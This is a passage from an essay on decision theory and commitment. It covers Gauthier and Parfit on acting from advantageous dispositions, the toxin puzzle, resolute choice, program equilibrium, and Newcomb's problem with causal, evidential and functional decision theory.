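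Suppose a manager in the duopoly acts as if each unit costs 37 when it costs 40. If the rival sees this, the biased firm makes 22 units, the rival makes 19, and the biased firm earns 418 instead of 400. If the rival doesn't see it and keeps making 20, the biased firm makes 21.5 and earns 397.75. A small distortion costs little because it keeps the firm close to its best output, and the firm gains much more when the rival cuts back. If the manager knows when his rival can see the bias, it raises the firm's average profit as long as the rival can see it more than one time in nine. An avenger can't choose a small distortion, because he either retaliates or he doesn't.

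False beliefs can be useful for the same reason. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter (2020) studied players who misjudge what their opponents will do. In equilibrium, each player chooses well given his mistaken belief, and neither could do better with a different bias. This assumes that if one player's bias changed, the other would adjust, as he could if he saw the change.

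The two firms that compete on price normally both charge 62 and earn 968. Suppose one owner always expects her rival to charge 7.50 more than he really will. If he knows about her mistake, she charges 64, he charges 62.50, and she earns 972. If he doesn't know and keeps charging 62, she earns about 961. Her mistake helps her only because he knows she will keep her price up and raises his own in response.

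### Telling who will cooperate

In most of these models, researchers assume how well people can see one another's preferences. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) measured something close to this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*. Participants talked in groups of three for half an hour. Each then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices.

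The participants cooperated 73.7% of the time. They were right in 80.7% of their predictions that someone would cooperate and 56.8% of their predictions that someone would defect. Random guessing would have made only 26.3% of the defection predictions right.

These figures are impressive for strangers, but they imply that about 60% of defections came from people whose partners expected them to cooperate. About 76% of all predictions were right, and someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right almost 74% of the time. Participants could also discuss the game beforehand, so they may have been judging one another's intentions for that game more than their settled dispositions.

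In the trust game, an investor risks 10 and gets back 13 from a promise-keeper or nothing from a cheat. She should invest only if she thinks the other player is more than 77% likely to keep his word. If 73.7% of people keep their word, she shouldn't trust a random stranger. But if she can judge people with the same accuracy, she should trust one who seems honest after half an hour, because he is 80.7% likely to keep it.

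But cheats benefit more than promise-keepers do. About 89% of promise-keepers seem honest, and each gets 7 when trusted, so they average 6.2. About 60% of cheats also seem honest, and each gets 20, so they average 12. If success decides which type spreads, cheats will multiply. Once promise-keepers fall below about 69% of the population, investors can no longer trust even the people who seem honest. Investors could prevent this only if fewer than about a third of cheats seemed honest to them.

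Honest people therefore need signs that are hard to imitate. One of Goetz's readers suggested that people could easily seem vengeful by boasting of having taken revenge on someone the listener would probably never meet. But boasting is weak evidence if anyone can do it. Goetz thought evolution had produced a solution other than fooling people about one's intentions. In *Passions Within Reason*, Frank pointed to involuntary expressions of emotion, including movements of facial muscles that most people can't control at will. A few people can control them, however, and a cheat with that ability would have a lot to gain.

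Frank also explained why cheats might never die out. Suppose two honest partners get 4 each, an honest person who meets a cheat gets 0, and a person can pay 1 to be sure of finding an honest partner. If more than three quarters of people are honest, trusting a stranger brings more on average than the 3 left after paying to check, so nobody checks and cheats do well. If fewer than three quarters are honest, people check, and cheats can't find partners. The population settles at about one cheat in four.

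### Programs that read each other's code

Goetz expected such disguises to stop working. In *Rationalists lose when others choose*, he claimed that nobody could fake the results of a brain scan. He also foresaw the exchange of source code. Computer scientists and game theorists have studied an extreme case of this, in which every player can read exactly how the others will decide.

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program to play for them, and the programs can read each other's source code. One program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise.

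Suppose the two owners in the duopoly let programs choose their managers' contracts. Each program rewards profit alone if the other owner's program is an exact copy of it, and rewards sales otherwise. If both owners submit this program, they earn 400 each. An owner who submits any other program faces a rival who rewards sales, and can earn at most 288. Neither owner gains by changing her program, although they play only once and care only about their own profits.

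Tennenholtz's program only compares its opponent's code with its own, so it doesn't have to predict what the opponent will do. But it will defect even against a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on an alternative by Caspar Oesterheld, whose program usually simulates the other program and copies its response. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each occasionally cooperates without simulating the other, which ends the chain.

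A mimic can't copy the cooperative program's text and still defect, since the same text produces the same behaviour. But a player could display one program and run another, so reading the code helps only if the reader also knows that this code will make the decision.

Even perfect transparency doesn't guarantee a good result. In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters report a theorem about two players who can make their commitments depend on each other's. Almost any outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what he could secure if the other tried to minimize his payoff. That includes full cooperation, but also lopsided bargains in which one player gets nearly everything.

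Showing an opponent everything can also be dangerous. In another example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its army's strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. So it refuses to let them in, and the war happens. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting each side reveal its secrets only if the other side's program is already committed to the agreed outcome. In theory, this makes any efficient outcome possible.

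Both sides can read each other in these models. But the employers Goetz worried about might read an applicant's code without showing their own. The applicant could then prove that he keeps his promises, but he would have no proof that the employers will keep theirs.

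## Whether it is rational to act on an advantageous disposition

Suppose an employer hires an applicant because his code proves that he keeps his promises. Years later, on his last day, he can keep one more promise, which would leave him somewhat worse off, or quietly break it. Being a promise-keeper got him the job, but that doesn't settle what he should do now. Under the strict definition of rationality, he should break the promise if keeping it brings him nothing he cares about. The philosopher David Gauthier thought this was the wrong way to judge acts. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, thought Gauthier had mistaken a good disposition for a good decision. An avenger whose threat has failed faces the same question, but has more to lose by acting on his disposition.

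### Gauthier's proposal

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts David Hume's story about two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. Suppose a farmer gains 5 from receiving help with the harvest and loses 2 by giving it. If they help each other, each has a net gain of 3. But the farmer whose crop ripens first is indifferent to his neighbour, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will know how he behaved. Once she has helped him, he would lose 2 and gain nothing by helping her. She can see this, so she doesn't help him, and neither gains anything.

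He would do best to promise his help, take hers and leave, which would bring him 5. But Gauthier assumes that she is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so he has to promise sincerely, and he can't do that while planning to break his word. His best available option is to make the promise and keep it, which brings him 3.

Gauthier argues that being rational doesn't limit what someone can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill does. He therefore rejects the reply that a rational farmer can't do better than harvest alone because of the sort of person he is. The farmer is able to help his neighbour and merely judges that he shouldn't. Gauthier thinks that if judging correctly by his own aim leaves the farmer worse off by that aim, the farmer has misunderstood what his aim gives him reason to do.

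In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit sets out the disagreement in terms of self-interest. On the standard theory, an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent. On Gauthier's theory, a disposition is rational if having it gives the agent the best expected results, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. On both theories, it is rational for the farmer to become trustworthy if he can. They differ only on whether it is rational for him to return the help once he has received it. Parfit thinks it could be rational to make yourself trustworthy and still irrational to keep your word.

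### Schelling's Case

Parfit tests Gauthier's theory with an example he names after Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Even if the man obeys, the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. *Rational Irrationality* (2005), a blog post, quotes what he then tells the robber: "I love my children. So please kill them." The robber can see that threats are now useless. He also has less reason to kill anyone, because a man in this state can't call the police.

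Parfit and Gauthier agree that it is rational for the man to take the drug. Under its influence, before the robber leaves, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these mad acts help the man by persuading the robber that he is immune to threats. If so, they would be rational on the standard theory too, and the example wouldn't distinguish between the two theories.

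Parfit therefore changed the example. The robber now watches the man take the drug and knows what it does, so he is convinced before the man does anything mad. The beatings and the burning do only harm. But they still come from the disposition that is best for the man to have at that moment, so they are rational on Gauthier's theory, as long as the harm is smaller than the benefit of being mad. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He points out that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to frustrate his own.

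Gauthier answered that "rationality" is a technical term in this debate, so it doesn't matter much how odd the result sounds. Parfit replied that he had been using the word in its ordinary sense, and that if Gauthier only meant to give it a new sense, his theory would be trivial.

A defender of Gauthier could instead make a slightly weaker claim. One reader of *Rational Irrationality* asked why a madman wouldn't irrationally open the safe. The drug has to cause the right kind of madness, because the family is safe only if the man won't respond to threats. The defender could therefore say that keeping the safe shut is rational, since the robber gives up because he expects it to stay shut, while burning the manuscripts is just an unlucky side effect of the drug.

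A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post that takes Parfit's side, makes a similar distinction. The post imagines a demon that tortures anyone whose reasoning is too good. The commenter replies that theories which assess policies (general rules for choosing) are for situations in which other people care what you would do but not why, and that they don't guarantee success against a demon that punishes good reasoning itself.

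This fallback position deals with the burnt manuscripts, but not with cases in which the same act both protects and ruins someone.

### Your Fatal Threat

Parfit's other example takes place on a desert island with two inhabitants, each of whom can see what the other is disposed to do. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who carries out every threat she makes. She plans to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off the bomb. His only way to stay free is to become a threat-ignorer, so he does, and he can reasonably expect her to leave him alone. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut, and they will both die if he ignores her.

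In his early work, Gauthier held what Parfit calls principle A, that if a person acquired a disposition because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better, it is rational for him to act on it. The man on the island had excellent reasons to become a threat-ignorer, so principle A implies that it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, and wrote "We are unmoved".

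He later moved to principle B, under which the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. The man loses that reason when he hears the threat, since his disposition is about to get him killed. Principle B then no longer supports acting on it.

Parfit then supposed that being a threat-ignorer had already given the man years of life, perhaps because he would otherwise have obeyed some fatal order long ago. Under principle B, he should again let the bomb go off. Parfit also added a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free instead of enslaved if he hands over the coconut. Parfit could see some appeal in staying loyal to a disposition to be trustworthy, but none in dying for a coconut because ignoring threats had once been useful.

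A disposition to ignore threats except when that would be disastrous would have been worthless to the man on the island, because every threat to explode the bomb is a threat of disaster. Gauthier thought that any such exception might make the disposition to ignore threats less valuable beforehand.

Principle C says that acting on a disposition is rational if the person has reason to believe that having it is making his life go better now. By this principle, the man can rationally hand over the coconut, whatever his history. Gauthier seemed to accept a similar principle when he discussed the drug, since he thought that the man's temporary madness was the rational disposition in that situation.

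| Principle | When acting on a disposition is rational | The bomb | The bomb, if the disposition once saved his life | A promise he could secretly break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | He had good reason to acquire it | Ignore the threat | Ignore the threat | Keep it |
| B | Acquiring it seems to have made his life better | Hand over the coconut | Ignore the threat | Keep it |
| C | Having it seems to make his life better now | Hand over the coconut | Hand over the coconut | Break it |

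The last column shows why principle C does not help Gauthier establish that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would be advantageous. Trustworthiness helps the farmer while he is asking for help. When he has to return it, the disposition is only a disadvantage, unless someone else is deciding at that moment whether to trust him. If no one is, principle C requires him to become selfish for just long enough to break his promise.

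Gauthier might answer that a truly trustworthy man couldn't do that, and that it makes no sense to call an act rational for someone who can't perform it. Parfit responds that only the man's own desires and dispositions stop him. If that were an excuse, a threat-ignorer who couldn't bring himself to hand over the coconut would be acting rationally even if the bomb then went off. His strong disposition may protect him from some kinds of blame, but it doesn't make his decision good.

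### Whether a useful theory is true

Gauthier also argued that people who accept his theory do better than people who accept the standard one. Someone who thinks it irrational to keep a costly promise may be unable to make one sincerely, and so may have to harvest alone.

In the original version of this argument, Gauthier began from the standard theory, on which it is rational for people to do whatever is best for them. He argued that it is best for them to stop believing the standard theory and believe his instead, so the change is rational by the standard theory itself. He concluded that his own theory was the true one.

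In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested the objection that Gauthier's conclusion doesn't follow whether the standard theory is true or false. If it is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two contradict each other. If it is false, its implications about what anyone should believe don't matter.

Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that his view was better for those who held it. Parfit thought the argument still confused a reason to want a belief with evidence for it. Suppose a demon rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would benefit from believing this, but the belief would still be false. Gauthier had imagined a demon that rewarded beliefs about rationality, and he accepted that some of the beliefs worth having would be false.

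Gauthier's best reply is in *Assure and Threaten*, where he denies that choosing is like believing. Beliefs aim at truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a belief can be useful and false. He thinks single acts have no similar aim of their own. A person's aim is for her life to go as well as possible, and he thinks she should judge her way of deliberating by how well it serves that aim. She should count both the acts it leads her to perform and the opportunities it opens, such as the chance to make a promise that others believe. A rational act is then whatever the best way of deliberating selects.

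This avoids Kagan's objection because Gauthier now claims that a way of deliberating is made rational by its benefits, and no longer infers that a theory is true from the benefits of believing it. But he does not prove that benefits should be measured for ways of deliberating rather than for individual acts. He concedes that the standard theory is consistent, and objects only that it defeats its own purpose when a better account is available.

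Parfit didn't regard this as a fault. If somebody punished good reasoning about facts, it would also harm the reasoner, but nobody concludes that crazy reasoning would then be good. In his view, a theory of rationality should accommodate the fact that irrationality is sometimes an advantage.

### Retaliation after deterrence has failed

The two theories differ most sharply over nuclear weapons. Suppose a government can prevent an attack only if it really intends to retaliate, but retaliating after an attack would kill millions of people and protect nobody. Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to form this intention, it is also rational to carry it out. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), where he held that it could be right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out.

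Gauthier called this inconsistent, because anyone who accepts a policy must accept the actions it requires. He said that to call an action irrational is to claim that it shouldn't be performed. Lewis agreed about what "irrational" meant but saw no inconsistency, because he was judging two different actions, forming an intention today and launching missiles tomorrow. He wrote that, sadly, the right action might cause the wrong one if deterrence fails.

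Parfit added that the policy doesn't strictly require the later action. The intention deters the enemy, and if the policy works, no missile is launched. Even when the harmful act does follow, as when the man on the drug burns his manuscripts, it is an unwelcome side effect of a disposition worth having, and accepting the disposition doesn't require calling the act rational.

Lewis gave Gauthier a better argument than the one Lewis was answering. To form an intention to retaliate, a leader would have to give himself something that would really move him to do it, such as a desire for revenge. Muttering "I shall retaliate" in a firm voice wouldn't be enough. Once he had that desire, retaliating would satisfy it and so would be rational. Lewis answered that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire might not fit with everything else the leader wanted.

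That answer holds for a true avenger, but not for a leader who, like the malicious plaintiff, comes to value revenge more than everything he loses by taking it.

Lewis also considered how to judge the officers who stand ready to retaliate. They have done what best protects their country, but they are also prepared to commit a massacre that would achieve nothing. He saw no need for a single verdict on them and considered them a strange mixture of good and evil. He also suspected that some vengefulness is inseparable from loyalty, since a man who loves his country is likely to treat its enemies as his own. If he was right, a principal who looks for loyal delegates may unintentionally choose a few vengeful ones. He nevertheless thought this puzzle had nothing to do with the deterrence that the United States actually practised.

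### The toxin puzzle

Lewis assumed that a person could form an intention while knowing that it would be irrational to carry it out. The philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that this was so easy. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink, and you are free to change your mind.

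You can earn the money without ever drinking the toxin, as long as you intend tonight to drink it. But if you expect to change your mind tomorrow, you don't have that intention. The contract forbids getting around this by hiring a hitman to kill you if you refuse the toxin, or by paying a hypnotist to implant the intention.

You would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars, so fear of the illness isn't what holds you back. Kavka's explanation is that an intention depends on reasons for the act itself. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink, but when the afternoon comes you will have no reason to drink, and the illness will be a very good reason not to. He compares intending with believing. Evidence limits what a person can believe, even when another belief would be convenient, and his reasons for acting limit what he can intend in the same way.

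This is also why a calm defender can't easily turn himself into an avenger.

Gauthier would drink the toxin. He imagines a variation in which you could prove your intention by spending the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth that would deliver the toxin at eight in the morning. This would be worth doing for a million dollars. Making up your mind to drink would be better still, because you would avoid the night on the couch. His opponent can agree with this and still say that drinking is pointless once the money is in the bank. Gauthier answers that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

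By this time he had replaced his principles about dispositions with a test for particular commitments. Honouring a commitment is rational if it leaves a person better off than if she had never made it, even when breaking it would bring her more. If the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, someone who drinks ends up $990,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention, so she should drink. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help ends up with 3, and he would have had 0 if he had never promised, so he should keep his promise.

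The test allows someone to break a foolish promise. Suppose he has promised to meet a friend "come what may", and then remembers that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He may break his word, because he would have done better to promise nothing. But he should keep a bargain that is merely poor. If he offers $100 for something worth more than that to him, and then learns that the seller would have taken $50, he should still pay, because he will be better off than if he had made no offer. If he felt free to back out of every deal he could have improved on, nobody would have reason to trade with him.

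Parfit's objection still applies after the change, since you keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin. Under the standard theory, too, you should become disposed by midnight to drink it if you can, and only the drinking afterwards is pointless. Gauthier can claim, however, that someone who sincerely accepts his test would find it much easier to earn the million.

Parfit thought it might be hard to accept such a theory just because accepting it would benefit us. Someone who can't convince himself that it is sensible to drink a useless poison is unlikely to change his mind by thinking about the money.

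### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defended a similar idea without relying on dispositions. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, explains how McClennen's resolute chooser works:

1. He looks for the plan that has the highest expected utility when he makes it.
2. He resolves to follow that plan.
3. When the time comes, he acts on the resolution, even if another act would now be better for him.

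Greene discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome in which such a person would do well. A shepherd leading his flock down a mountain meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only one scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or fall over a cliff. The shepherd and the wolf would both be better off if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over his juiciest lamb. The wolf can tell what the shepherd intends.

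Once the flock is safe, a shepherd who judges each act separately has no reason to give up the lamb. The wolf knows this and attacks. A resolute shepherd sees at the start that giving up one lamb is worth it to save half his flock, so he resolves to do it and follows through, without needing to take a drug or become fond of wolves. McClennen described his theory as a case for rationality as "a positive capacity, not a liability".

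Greene also answers the common complaint that examples like this merely reward irrational people. The wolf responds to whether the shepherd will hand over the lamb, not to how the shepherd reasons. It would spare the flock of a shepherd who gave up the lamb out of guilt or by mistake, and attack the flock of one who was too muddled to give it up. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the wolf is like the demon that punishes good reasoning. But it doesn't prove that handing over the lamb is rational, and Greene accepts that one could still defend the standard theory by admitting that rationality is sometimes a liability.

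Greene also finds a gap in McClennen's theory. A resolute chooser benefits only if he makes his resolution before the other party decides how to treat him. Suppose the wolf had watched the shepherd from a ridge and decided what to do before the shepherd knew it was there. The shepherd would have had no resolution for the wolf to detect, and afterwards he would see no reason to give it anything. Greene proposes asking which plan would have been best from the beginning, whether or not the person ever thought about it. This brings his view close to theories that assess policies, which philosophers developed mainly for encounters with accurate predictors.

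### The avenger whose threat has failed

Suppose the defender who becomes an avenger to keep challengers away had good reason to expect that his disposition would prevent half of all challenges. He could then expect 5.5, instead of the 4 he would get by always yielding. A challenger challenges him anyway. He can yield and get 4, or retaliate and get 1, and he will never meet her or anyone else in this position again.

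| Standard | What it asks | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | Which act is better for him now? | Yielding |
| Principle A | Did he have good reason to become an avenger? | Retaliating |
| Principle B | Has becoming an avenger made his life better? | Yielding |
| Principle C | Is being an avenger making his life better now? | Yielding |
| Gauthier's 1994 test | Would retaliating leave him better off than never having threatened? | Yielding |
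| Resolute choice | Was this the best plan when he made it? | Retaliating |

Some of these answers change if he has a longer career. Suppose that nine earlier challengers left him alone because of his temper. If he retaliates against the tenth, he ends up with 91, compared with 40 if he had always yielded. Under Principle B, he should now retaliate, although retaliating would bring him 3 less than yielding and no challengers remain to deter.

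Principle C instead supports retaliating if more challengers are to come who will judge him by his scowl and never hear what he did today. Being an avenger is then still useful to him. Under the standard theory, he should take the 4 and go on scowling, if he can yield once without losing the temper that makes the scowl convincing.

Gauthier's 1994 test also gives different verdicts on the promise-keeper and the avenger. The promise-keeper in the trust game ends up with 7 and would have had nothing if the investor hadn't trusted him, so under the test it is rational for him to keep his word. The avenger who retaliates gets 1 but could have had 4 by never threatening anyone, so under the test it is not rational for him to retaliate. The shopkeeper who ignores the gangster gets 0 when his shop burns and would have had 6 if he had been known to pay, so by the same reasoning it would be rational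 for him to pay.

Gauthier explains the difference with another pair of farmers, who share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing because the other needs the lane and would maintain it alone. The other threatens to let the lane fall into ruin. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than doing all the work himself. A person who keeps a successful promise has gained something that makes the burden of keeping it worthwhile, whereas a person who carries out a failed threat has gained nothing from it and takes on a further loss.

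Gauthier had defended the rationality of deterrence more than once, and he admitted that this result would be personally embarrassing. The result applies to a threat considered by itself, and later in the article he turns to policies that cover more than one occasion. For a single encounter, though, his test implies, as Parfit and Lewis hold, that the avenger should yield. Someone who accepts the test therefore can't sincerely make such a threat. A challenger who knows that a defender accepts it will treat him like any other rational defender, and the defender will get 4.

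Whichever theory is right, a principal does better with a delegate who will retaliate, if he deters enough challengers. If McClennen is right, that delegate could be clear-headed and retaliate because he had judged the plan best and resolved to follow it. But if Parfit is right, a clear-headed delegate will see that retaliation is pointless once he is challenged, so the principal needs someone whose temper will make him retaliate anyway.

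## Predictors that reward irrationality

A challenger who judges a defender's temper correctly has predicted what the defender would do. In a footnote to *Rationalists lose when others choose*, Goetz wrote that the paradox of revenge is very similar to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about someone who makes such predictions. He suggested discussing revenge instead, because it is less confusing and closer to real life. He thought the main advantage of Newcomb's problem was that people don't get distracted by ways of fooling the other party about their intentions.

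### The two boxes

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which a man faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. He can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected him to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected him to take both.

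| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| He takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| He takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both boxes get $11,000. Yet whatever is in the opaque box, a person gets $1,000 more by taking both.

In the challenger-defender game, retaliating corresponds to taking one box, and yielding corresponds to taking both. Retaliating lowers the defender's payoff by 3, just as taking one box means giving up $1,000, but challengers leave a defender alone if they expect him to retaliate. A defender they expect to yield faces a challenge, just as a person predicted to take both boxes finds the opaque box empty.

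The main difference is what the chooser knows. The predictor and the challenger both predict his choice before he makes it, but the opaque box hides the predictor's prediction from him. A defender can tell what the challenger predicted, because she has already challenged him. The defender is more like someone in a variant with two transparent boxes, who can see that there is no million and has to decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind as well.

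In the transparent variant, a person who sees the million still has to leave $1,000 behind. Like the promise-keeper and unlike the avenger, he gives something up even when he succeeds.

### Causes and evidence

Philosophers disagree about how to calculate the expected utility of an act when the act is evidence of something it can't cause.

Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it would cause. If *p* is the chance that the million is in the box, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Nothing the man does now can change *p*, so he should take both.

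Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what they would expect to happen if they learned that they had performed it. A man who learns that he has taken one box can be 99% sure that it contains a million dollars, so on this view he should take one box. He should do this even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, because he would then expect $510,000 from one box and $491,000 from both.

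Evidential reasoning looks worse in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. On the simplest version of evidential decision theory, a man should refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign that he has the lesion. A causal theorist would smoke, since refusing won't remove the lesion.

Neither causal nor evidential decision theory justifies retaliating against a challenger who has already moved. Retaliation can't undo the challenge, and it can't be evidence that there was no challenge, because the avenger already knows there was one. So an evidential theorist who would take one box in Newcomb's problem would still yield to a challenger, and would also take both boxes if both were transparent.

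### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box often ask those who take both why they aren't rich if they are so smart. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that he never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the boxes when he chose. He agrees with the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper that if a good predictor richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded", since the irrational choice doesn't cause the reward.

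Lewis regretted that evidential theorists didn't have to accept that a predictor can reward irrationality. If a predictor tried to treat them as Newcomb's predictor treats causal theorists, she would announce that she will leave a million only for people she expects to make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. But her announcement would make that choice excellent evidence of being a millionaire, and therefore rational by those standards, so such a predictor is impossible. An evidential theorist can therefore never expect, at the moment of choice, that his own rationality will leave him poor, whereas a causal theorist can. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

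*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend the evidential side in Newcomb's problem. They argue that people who take one box get more on average than people who take both, and that everybody can see this in advance, so a causal theorist knowingly takes the option that does worse.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) dismissed this argument from average returns because evidential theorists can also predictably lose money, and Ahmed and Price were defending it against him. In his example, the Yankees beat the Red Sox nine times out of ten. Mary can bet on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win.

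Whether Mary hears that she will win or that she will lose, evidential reasoning favours the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. So the evidential theorist in *No Regrets* always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while a causal theorist always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, objected that the example was subtly incoherent and averaged over the wrong set of acts. Ahmed thinks we should judge an option by what the chooser can foresee from her evidence when she chooses. Once Mary has heard that she will win her bet, she can foresee that betting on the Red Sox will bring her more. But Schwarz, in his blog post *Why ain'cha rich?* (also the title of Lewis's paper), points out that this standard is the evidential theorist's own,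 so Ahmed's argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

### Equal opportunities

Average returns are also misleading if some people had better opportunities than others. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells replaces the predictor with an observer who puts the million in the box for people with blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed man takes one box and a green-eyed man takes both. The blue-eyed man becomes far richer, although he leaves $1,000 behind each time for no reason.

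Wells thinks that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are in much the same position. Suppose the predictor looks for some neural property that such people tend to have. Those who have it usually get a chance at the million and the rest usually don't, which explains why one-boxers end up richer without implying that they chose better. An evidential theorist could reply that eye colour has nothing to do with a person's choice, whereas the predictor is looking for signs of that choice.

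Wells then describes a game in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. A player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems a plain waste of money. But a predictor has already guessed what the player will do, and has set a light:

- on, if the box contains the cheque and she expects the player to take it for free;
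- off, if it contains the bill and she expects the player to pay;
- on or off by the toss of another coin in the other two cases.

The player can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the predictor is always right, and an evidential theorist sees that the light is on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have predicted it, and in that case the light is on only if the box contains the cheque. So she expects to gain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it contains the bill, so she expects to gain about $2,667. She therefore pays. If the light is off, similar reasoning leads her to expect a loss of about $3,667 if she pays and $4,000 if she doesn't, so she also pays in that case.

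She knows in advance that she will do this, and that paying for the box every time would lose her $2,000 on average. She therefore pays the $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, for an average net loss of $1,000. A causal theorist looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000.

Ahmed replied that this comparison is unfair too, because the two players start with different evidence about how they will reason later. Weatherson answered that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where one player expects the opaque box to be full and the other expects it to be empty.

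Weatherson also constructed a game in which an evidential theorist averages 42 and a follower of one version of causal decision theory averages 127. One of the prizes is 400, and if it were below 60, the evidential theorist would do better. But both players make the same choice at the only point where that prize is available, so its size is irrelevant to their disagreement.

### What counts as the same choice

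In Schwarz's view, average returns matter only if the people we compare faced the same choice, and the two sides disagree about what counts as the same choice. A causal theorist compares people who faced the same circumstances outside their control, including the contents of the boxes. Ahmed compares people who had the same information. Others compare everyone who played by the same rules. The table shows which choice does better on each comparison, assuming a good predictor and a challenger who usually judges defenders correctly.

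| What has to be the same | Opaque box | Both boxes transparent | Defender facing a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the chooser's control | Take both | Take both | Yield |
| The chooser's information | Take one | Take both | Yield |
| Only the rules of the game | Take one | Take one | Retaliate |

Schwarz prefers the first comparison but admits he can't justify it without begging the question, and he thinks the others can't justify theirs either. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument from riches doesn't settle the debate. An avenger needs the third comparison, which includes the challengers who left him alone.

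### Choosing a policy

Yudkowsky and Soares build their theory around the third comparison. A person who follows functional decision theory asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, instead of which act would. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a person and an accurate predictor's model of her are related in the same way. When she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty, so she takes one box. But she would smoke in the lesion problem, because a lesion doesn't contain a model of her reasoning.

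They apply the theory to a blackmailer who has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program herself. She starts it only if she predicts that he will pay. Causal and evidential theorists would both pay once the program was running, so she blackmails them, though they would gladly have paid in advance for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

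A functional decision theorist refuses to pay even after receiving the letter, without having committed to refusing beforehand. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs the theorist $900 on average, while a policy of paying would cost him $1,000. If she made this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, he would pay.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham had proposed a related view, cohesive decision theory, in 2010. Roughly, a person should follow the plan she would have wanted to bind herself to, given what she believed before she learned anything about her situation. As in Greene's proposal, it doesn't matter whether she ever made the plan.

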